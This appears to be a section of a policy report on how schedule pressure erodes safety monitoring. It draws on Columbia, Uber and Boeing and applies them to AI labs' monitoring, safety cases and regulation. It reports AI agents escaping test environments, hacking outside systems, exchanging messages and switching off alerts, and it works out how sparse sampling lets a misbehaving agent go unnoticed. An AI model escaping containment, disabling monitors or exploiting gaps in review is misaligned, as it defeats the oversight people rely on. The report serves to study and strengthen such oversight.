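Anthropic saves computing by sampling. It reviews 0.2% of some internal traffic, Diario TI reports, including the traffic in which the incidents in its cybersecurity tests occurred. Sampling works well for estimating how common a behaviour is, but it is unlikely to stop a break-in. At a rate of 0.2%, a single dangerous session has a one in 500 chance of review, and an agent would have to misbehave in about 350 sessions before the chance of catching it even once passed 50%.

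### Costs outside the overhead figure

The 20% covers only computing and excludes staff. False alarms keep OpenAI from paging staff around the clock about every alert. As of October, it would page staff at night only about alerts from training its most advanced models. Alerts from most other work reached people during office hours, and the company had turned off paging for employees' use of Codex. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week, so most alerts that arise at random times would have to wait. The 30-minute rule also depends on someone being there to apply it. Some critical alerts can pause work automatically, but in October OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

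Privacy limits what a monitor can read. Employees' sessions with a coding agent may contain personal or confidential material, and OpenAI says it designed the internal system to show reviewers only narrowly defined problems. The limits are tighter for customers. Some have contracts under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. OpenAI does not routinely send flagged customer conversations to its reviewers. The system can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This protects customers' secrets, but OpenAI's staff may not learn of a problem that affects many customers.

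Slower research may be the largest of these drawbacks, and it is the hardest to measure. In August Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Much of that delay came from moving work to more secure systems, so monitoring accounts for only part of it. Over a year, the 6% overhead in the earlier example would equal 22 days of the whole company's computing. By comparison, OpenAI's two pauses lasted about six weeks in total, though they stopped only some of its work.

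In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of being told to. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving agents must have an approved safety case before it starts, and that each request to a model goes through only if Control Room confirms that the job may continue. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request, so a fault there can halt research across the company. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour slow the release of its models.

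## Company practices that protect monitoring from being cut

At Uber, Boeing and OpenAI, the people who turned down or delayed a safeguard usually had a schedule to meet, and anyone who objected had to prove that the danger was real. A company can change both conditions with rules that give the decision to someone without a schedule to meet, fund monitoring from a separate budget, or forbid work to start until the monitor is running. NASA's handling of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is an unusually well-documented example of what happens without such rules, and NASA later tried to introduce some of them.

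### The photographs NASA turned down

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam from the fuel tank struck its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. Three tracking cameras might have shown the impact clearly, but one lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained, and one filmed only the top of the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), cuts to budgets and camera staff appeared to have weakened NASA's ability to film launches.

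Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification* reproduces the board's account of what followed. Engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit, which the US military could have taken. On 22 January the military began planning to take them, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for images. The managers said they did not.

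Ham was concerned that turning the shuttle for the photographs would interrupt science experiments. According to one person's notes, she also said that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. Managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough, but nobody had asked the military how good they would be or what they would cost. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

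The engineers then learned that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". To get the images, they had to show that the damage was serious, which was what they needed the images to find out. They could not determine this from their computer model, because NASA had calibrated it on debris about 400 times smaller. The engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, heard about a possible request and left the decision to the shuttle's managers. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

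According to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), Ham told reporters in July that she had never received a formal request for images. This fits the board's account, because the requests had gone through informal channels and an engineering department outside her team. Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. But NASA gave up any chance of a rescue or repair to save some experiment time.

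Schedule pressure also contributed. Ham was due to help manage the next launch, and under NASA's rules a serious foam problem would have delayed it. That could have held up a space station module that NASA had promised to launch on 19 February 2004. The board concluded that the programme's concern about the foam strike was mostly for the schedule, not the shuttle in orbit.

### An authority with no schedule to keep

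The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety and exemptions from technical rules. Its safety staff depended largely on the programme for funding. The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant exemptions, and it would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted headquarters to directly control the programme's safety staff, much as the Challenger commission had recommended in 1986.

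The main advantage of an independent safety authority is that Rocha could have taken his request to someone who had nothing to lose if the next launch was delayed. However, such an authority usually still reports to someone responsible for the schedule, which is its main weakness.

NASA set up a technical authority in 2005 and soon reorganised it. The authority was seriously tested in June 2006, before the second flight after the accident, when O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recommended against launching because parts of the tank could still shed foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. O'Connor and Scolese did not press their objection further, and the flight returned safely.

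The reform therefore gave NASA's safety chief a formal say but not a veto. Even so, O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle's managers in 2003, put his objection on record in 2006, and the head of the agency had to answer it. NASA also began inspecting the heat shield in orbit on every flight, so engineers no longer had to argue for a look at the wing. This may have been the more durable change, because it did not depend on anyone's courage. The safe return of all 22 flights after Columbia is weak evidence that the reform worked, since NASA had also flown 87 in a row without losing a shuttle between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

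Uber's separate safety department existed too briefly to add much evidence.

### Safety cases and gates

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides one large claim into smaller ones that people can check. For a test of an AI agent's hacking ability, the large claim might be that the agent will not harm any outside system. This could depend on three smaller claims:

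- the network blocks connections to the outside;
- a monitor detects attempts to get around the block;
- someone stops the run before an attempt does harm.

Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of a trial in which staff deliberately tried to break out. If a manager removes the monitor, the second claim fails and nothing can trigger the response described in the third. The manager then has to find another argument that the test is safe, which is harder than cutting a budget item.

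UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to argue in a safety case that their product is safe, submit the argument to independent assessment and keep measuring whether its claims hold in service. A company that claims its car rarely misses a pedestrian, for example, has to keep counting the misses, so monitoring becomes part of the evidence for safety. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors or set a pass mark. It mainly concerns products that operate without human supervision, so it fits less well for a prototype with a safety operator, like Uber's car in Tempe.

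The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. That type of aircraft had a safety case, but in his official 2009 review Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. OpenAI's safety case before its September incident also relied on assumptions that proved wrong, but the company had written them down, so it could identify which ones had failed.

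Release gates counter the pressure to cut monitoring as a launch approaches, because a team that agreed on its release conditions months earlier will find it harder to decide in the final week that the monitor is optional. However, the conditions have to be clear. Anthropic (2026) found that the capability levels it had chosen as triggers for stricter safeguards were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

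Checking whether a monitor is running is much easier than checking whether a model could help make a weapon, so monitoring is a good condition for a gate. There are strong reasons to require it before testing as well as before release. Herzberg's death and the Hugging Face breach both happened during tests, when developers knew least about how their systems would behave. If a team must have a monitor for its first test, it will also have one at launch, when adding one would cause the most delay.

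OpenAI's main safeguard requirements applied later in the process. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking. For hacking, it also required them before large-scale internal use. Only a "Critical" model needed the full set of safeguards during development, although OpenAI required some security controls earlier. The July breach began in a test of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case before any research job with agents starts.

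Researchers can fairly object that requiring conditions to be met before every test would slow harmless work, so a company can match those conditions to what the system can reach. A model that can't run code or use a network needs little supervision during a test, and so does a robot hanging from a harness in an empty room.

### Error budgets

Google uses error budgets to settle a similar dispute between speed and reliability. Engineers set a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1% as the amount of failure they allow. Over 30 days, that is 43.2 minutes. If a faulty update takes the service down for 30 minutes and a second failure lasts 15, the budget is exhausted, and the team stops launching new features until the service is back within its target. Urgent repairs and security fixes can still go ahead.

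The practice counters production pressure because it gives developers who want to launch a reason to prevent failures. Managers also agree on the number before they know whose launch it will delay. Many other software companies have copied the practice, but most of the evidence that it works comes from Google's own engineers, who have described it in detail. The rule also depends on senior managers refusing to grant exceptions.

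An error budget suits failures that are frequent, easy to count and reversible. Catastrophes are none of these. Suppose a company tolerates one disaster in 1,000 years, but the true rate is one in 50. It would still have about a 90% chance of getting through its first five years without a disaster. Its budget would then look untouched, and managers could take this as permission to move faster. The first disaster would use up the allowance for centuries, and pausing launches would not undo the deaths.

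A laboratory could more sensibly set an error budget for gaps in monitoring, because these are common enough to count. If it wanted monitors to cover 99.9% of its agents' running time, a team with one agent running continuously would have to stop after 43 unmonitored minutes in a month. Someone outside the laboratory would need to check the measurement. By OpenAI's own estimate in March 2026, its coding agents would have stayed within such a budget, but METR and Redwood Research later found a gap that may have been 100 times what the budget would allow.

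### Who pays for the monitor and who signs it away

Keeping a monitor's computing budget outside the team's allocation removes the team's incentive to switch the monitor off. For example, if a research team has 1,200 units of computing and the monitor adds 20% to whatever the team runs, the team can do 1,000 units of research with the monitor on or 1,200 with it off. The team is then tempted on every project to turn the monitor off and do 20% more research. If the company instead gives the team 1,000 units and runs the monitor from a central reserve, the team gains nothing by turning it off.

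The Columbia board's proposal to fund safety staff from headquarters followed the same logic, but it would not have protected them from cuts to NASA as a whole. The board found that the agency had struggled throughout its history to maintain safety programmes as its budgets changed. A central reserve moves the decision to someone with a wider view, but that person can still cut the funding.

Written sign-off requires whoever removes a safeguard to give a reason and sign it. This makes it harder to remove safeguards through small decisions that nobody else notices, as happened at Uber. It can also expose a bad reason. When NASA cancelled its request for photographs of Columbia, its liaison officer told the military that the agency had found its own resources and no longer needed help. If a manager had been required to sign that explanation and send it to the engineers, the engineers could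 have pointed out that they still had no pictures.

NASA's experience also shows that sign-offs become less effective when nobody reviews them. The shuttle programme had thousands of signed waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and more than a third had gone ten years without review. A sign-off with an expiry date would work better, because the safeguard would return unless someone justified removing it again. Managers may resist signing because of the legal risk, but that reluctance can be useful if it makes them keep the safeguard.

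Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of this practice. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must follow that description or track and disclose noteworthy departures from it, generally in the next report. Outsiders can therefore learn that Anthropic has cut a safeguard, but perhaps months later, and the company does not necessarily need approval from anyone outside the project before making the cut.

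### Near misses and protected dissent

Near-miss reporting makes it harder for managers to treat an uneventful record as proof of safety. NASA has run a confidential reporting program for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and others report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, people can report mistakes without admitting them to the FAA, which could punish them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days.

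The scheme's survival for half a century suggests that people trust it. But the reports are voluntary, so a rise in their number can mean either more danger or more willingness to report. Having a scheme also does not ensure that staff will use it. NASA ran the aviation scheme, yet the Columbia board found that staff seldom used the shuttle programme's own hazard reports.

At an AI laboratory, an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment is a near miss. Under a useful scheme for reporting near misses, whoever approved OpenAI's next test would have learned that agents had been seen exchanging messages in May 2026.

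Protected dissent is meant to counter the fear of annoying a manager. NASA had put up posters urging staff to speak up if something was unsafe, and Rocha quoted them in the email he did not send. He had already raised his concern with a manager, and an earlier email asking whether the astronauts could inspect the wing had received no answer. A second person to write to, with a duty to reply, would have helped him more than encouragement.

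Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. One option is an executive who does not answer to the official in charge of the policy. Anthropic must investigate, tell its board about reports every quarter and protect the people who made them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. OpenAI's 2025 framework let any employee report a possible violation, and employees could ask for a summary of test results and of the safety advisers' recommendations.

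The two OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests reached top executives, who told them the tests had to move quickly. The problem was that the people who heard the objection also wanted the tests finished. A stronger rule would send such warnings to someone without a deadline, or stop the work until someone answers them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts does the latter, but it applies to warnings from monitors, not from employees. Staff who fear dismissal also need legal protection, which no company policy can fully replace.

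### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

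The argument for the clause is strongest for misuse, because withholding dangerous instructions protects fewer people if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. It is much weaker for monitoring a company's own agents, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make those agents safer. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of a serious escape in a year. The chance of at least one escape is about 9.6%. A sixth laboratory with the same weak monitoring raises it to about 11.4%, adding almost its full 2 percentage points.

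The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet if the rival has very little protection. Several companies with the same clause could each relax their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. The duty to announce any change is more valuable, since it would at least let employees, customers and regulators object.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. The company's leadership could accept or reject them, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. The framework did not create an independent safety authority.

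### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI had a separate team, called Preparedness, that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied.

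Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. Constantin's original article argued that no single team had an overview of them all any more. If true, this would be a serious loss, because OpenAI's July response had already suffered when warnings did not reach the right people. But Jain may have that overview, and specialists inside research teams can learn about dangerous plans earlier than a separate department would. According to Constantin, the company described the reorganisation as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

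ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar among several senior people who left around the same time. It also lists departing business executives, so the turnover was not confined to safety. Whatever the team is called, its ability to protect monitoring depends on whether Jain can stop a test over the objections of the people who want its results, which is unclear from the public statements.

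### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Among the large laboratories, Anthropic had the clearest rule for when to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with version 3.0 of its policy.

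Anthropic gave a competitive reason for dropping its promise to pause development. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. A board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

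The new policy still committed Anthropic to holding back a highly capable model if the company had a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that it had yet to match. Neither commitment covered a close race against careless rivals, when pressure to cut safeguards would be greatest. If Anthropic relied heavily on the argument that others were just as dangerous, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company would have to approve the risk report. In other cases, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve it.

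The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change in advance but argues that it broke promises that others had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another's commitments. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, which is a general weakness of voluntary gates, because the company that promises to stop also decides whether the promise still applies.

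However, the old policy did lead to a new monitoring safeguard. Anthropic says that the need to meet its own standard pushed it to develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the stricter safeguards into operation in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and later work made the classifiers far cheaper to run.

Version 3.0 relies more on non-binding public goals. One was for Anthropic to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. Another goal was to collect records of all critical AI development work and have AI check them for problems, including misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models. The first result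 shows that a non-binding goal can lead to completed work, but Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to delay a product.

Anthropic has since slowed down without its original promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely, although he opposes stopping altogether. He also reports that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. These evaluators could notice a missing monitor early, but they would also need the power to stop work to count as an independent safety authority. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep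 up. The original promise also covered training, and it applied whether or not the chief executive thought a pause was wise.

### Robinson's criticism

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that written rules were not enough. According to The Indian Express, he complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and relies on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear.

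According to People Matters, Robinson wants laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He proposes that they draw on safety expertise from other fields and develop new science before building much more capable systems. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* explains that this science would have to show that such systems behave safely when nobody is watching.

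OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI had in fact paused training twice in 2026 and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But both pauses came after agents had already got out, which is the pattern Robinson criticised.

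A good argument for learning from gradual release is that tests before launch leave out much of what real users do. Gradual release works best when the first failures are small and reversible. Robinson's comparison with aviation also has limits, because Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX shows that an industry with layers of protection can still let schedule pressure weaken them.

### Musk's objection and the xAI lawsuit

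Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, rejects the idea of a separate safety department. He argues that such departments lack power and that safety should be everyone's job.

The first half of his argument has good support. NASA had a safety organisation in 2003, and its staff were largely silent while managers decided not to photograph Columbia's wing. A safety department can also give engineers an excuse to leave safety to someone else. But the Columbia board drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness and recommended giving safety staff their own money and authority. Making safety everyone's job does not settle who decides when a manager wants to ship without a monitor that an engineer wants. At Tesla, engineers proposed eye tracking and executives turned them down.

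Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports on a complaint that former xAI engineer Devin Kim filed in a California court in June 2026. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He says that Musk expected the company to do appropriate safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. According to the complaint, Ba abruptly dismissed Kim in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders.

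Kim is suing xAI and its parent company SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, and the published details give only his side. Kim has direct knowledge of events, but he also has a public position to defend because he now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks he says he raised. If his account is right, even the support of the company's founder did not protect safety work from a supervisor who opposed it. Kim would have needed a way to reach the company's leaders without going through Ba, and protection from dismissal until they had heard his case.

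## Laws and standards that require monitoring

A company can drop its own safety promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up its commitment to pause. But if the law requires a monitoring safeguard, a project manager can argue only about how to comply and cannot waive the requirement to meet a launch date.

The law also changes what the safeguard costs. In the last row of the earlier break-even table, a $2 million monitor paid for itself only if an incident was at least 58% likely, largely because it also delayed the launch, which cost $5 million. Much of the cost of a delay comes from rivals shipping first. If every rival has to fit the same monitor and the $5 million cost disappears, the threshold falls to $2m ÷ (0.6 × $20m), or about 17%, excluding any fine. If the product cannot legally go on sale without the monitor, the manager doesn't need to estimate the probability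 of an incident.

### Rules for cars

| Rule | What it requires | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | A system that warns drivers who look away from the road | New models from July 2024; all new cars and vans from 7 July 2026 | No approval, so no sale; fines of up to €30,000 per car |
| UN Regulation 157 | A data recorder and driver monitoring in cars with automated lane keeping | January 2021 | Loss of approval |
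| China's GB 47955-2026 | Data recording and other safety requirements for driver assistance | 1 January 2027 | Companies may not make, import or sell cars that fail the standard |
| US crash-reporting order | Reports of serious crashes within five days | Current version from 16 June 2025 | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series |

The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) lists a distraction warning among five features that new cars must now have. Under the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap. At lower speeds, down to 20 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. In 3.5 seconds, a car travels 49 metres at 50 km/h and 126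 metres at 130 km/h. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

The system has to watch a zone that lies more than 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windscreen, so it need not warn a driver who holds a phone up in front of the windscreen. Carmakers may also let the system switch itself off while a driver-assistance system with its own "appropriate" driver monitoring is running. A separate UN regulation covers those assistance systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 governments adopted a UN regulation based on the EU's distraction rule, which makes the rule easier for other countries to apply.

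In automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system, the car drives itself on divided roads and the person must take over when asked. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a recorder that logs every time the system switches on or off, every request to take over and the reason for it, and every emergency manoeuvre, detected collision and severe failure. Investigators can then tell whether the person or the car was in control. The recorder must be working before the system can switch on, and if it fails during a trip, the car must ask the driver to take over. This makes the recorder harder to neglect than a camera like Uber's, which recorded Vasquez while the car drove whether or not anyone watched the video.

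The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it sounds a warning for up to 15 seconds, then asks the driver to take over, and normally waits at least ten more seconds before it starts slowing to a stop. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds or longer, which is about 2 km at 130 km/h. Such a delay would be reckless in a Level 2 car and is tolerable here only because the car is supposed to handle the road by itself. The UN's treaty record, United Nations (2020), lists 57 parties to the regulation, not including the US.

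China's standard applies to Level 2 systems, or combined driver assistance. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China have such systems, and more than 30% have a version that follows a navigation route. The standard sets requirements for performance, data recording and how the car communicates with its driver, which assessors will check through track tests, road tests and document reviews. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) adds that the standard also covers user instructions and training. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the April 2026 draft included monitoring of the driver's state and that the public had one week to comment on the draft.

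### What the US requires instead

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes but does not require them to install anything. For a Level 2 car, a company must report a crash if the driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The amendment extended the reporting deadline from one day to five (Mayer Brown, 2025). Fines grow daily for each missing report, so a single late report would take about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to reach the maximum, while 100 withheld reports would reach it in 50 days.

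NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a company to report only the crashes it hears about, whether from its own cars, customers, news reports or lawsuits. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that Ford's remote data system did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off, and that carmakers differed in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data were probably incomplete. A carmaker that monitors its cars more closely finds more crashes and looks worse, so in this respect the order discourages monitoring. In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to notify its maker of a reportable crash and to record whether the system was on and which alerts it gave.

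The reports are still useful. They helped lead NHTSA to investigate the self-driving company Avride in May 2026, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

No U.S. federal rule requires driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, though Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system, uses a camera to monitor drivers. The NTSB's report covers two 2024 BlueCruise crashes that killed three people. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen, but each brief glance at the road reset the camera's timer. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB found an "urgent need" for American performance requirements and asked NHTSA to require carmakers' systems to count repeated short glances and detect phones in the driver's line of sight. NHTSA had not responded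 by the time of Covington's midyear review.

A 2021 law directed NHTSA to require technology that detects impaired drivers, and the NTSB notes that the agency missed Congress's deadline. The rule was still pending in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. plans mandate for driver monitoring tech in all new vehicles* (2026). NHTSA also rates new cars for buyers, and PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* reports that the agency's proposed schedule would add drowsiness monitoring to these ratings in model year 2036.

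Production pressure can influence a regulator, and an industry can sometimes get a rule postponed even though a project manager cannot waive it. In early 2025, NHTSA required better seat-belt warnings in front seats by September 2026 and in rear seats by September 2027. Carmakers replied that they might have to delay or cancel models, and in April 2026 NHTSA moved both dates to September 2028. Congress also gave Boeing years to complete the 737 MAX retrofit.

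### The EU's AI Act

One of the EU AI Act's two sets of monitoring duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The system must log events automatically, and its provider must keep the logs for at least six months, collect data on how the system performs after sale, and report serious incidents. The usual deadline for a report is 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher.

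An AI agent that writes code or looks for security flaws is not automatically a high-risk system, so these duties would probably not have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

The other set covers general-purpose models. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, document and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists AI acting outside human control among the risks that providers must address. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales. For a company with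 $40 billion in sales, 3% is $1.2 billion, which is more than most monitors cost.

Article 55 does not mention chain-of-thought monitoring or activation classifiers. A provider has to reduce the risk and can choose how.

### The dispute over internal tests

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face breach resulted from internal tests, and OpenAI never planned to sell the model that did most of the hacking. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market.

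A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. The exception for real-world conditions gives this reading some support, since an agent on the live internet has left the laboratory, although legislators wrote that exception for planned trials. Oddly, the reading would also mean that a laboratory running dangerous tests without a monitor breaks no rule as long as nothing escapes. Punishment would then depend on luck, and the law would not require anyone to monitor the next test.

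KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* describes a broader basis for a case. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of developing their models, which would be hard without looking at internal tests. This argument is weaker for a research model that never leaves the company than for one the company later sells, because the duty belongs to providers of models on the market.

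Timing could also matter, because the Hugging Face breach took place in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI's September incident happened after the Commission gained enforcement powers, but the agent only reached a public chatbot.

KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's test partner, Irregular, misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be simulated, so Claude had real internet access. Claude entered the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords. If a laboratory's duties cover internal tests, they should also cover tests that a contractor runs for it. Otherwise, the laboratory could avoid those duties by outsourcing the tests.

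OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before they made their incidents public, according to The Indian Express. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technology, convened a panel of scientific advisers. The Commission's AI Office then asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Those people said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

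### California's SB 53 and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must follow its plan and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the AI Act does, though it doesn't require any particular monitor.

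Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach, which caused neither, would not qualify on that ground. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that switched off OpenAI's alerts during coding work came closer to meeting this definition, but a company could still argue that the risk had not materially increased.

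The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is half the price of the monitor in the break-even example, so the fine alone would not persuade a manager to buy it, though publicity and a court order might.

SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, but need not show that the company broke the law, which matters because running a test without a monitor may be dangerous but legal. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief their directors at least every quarter.

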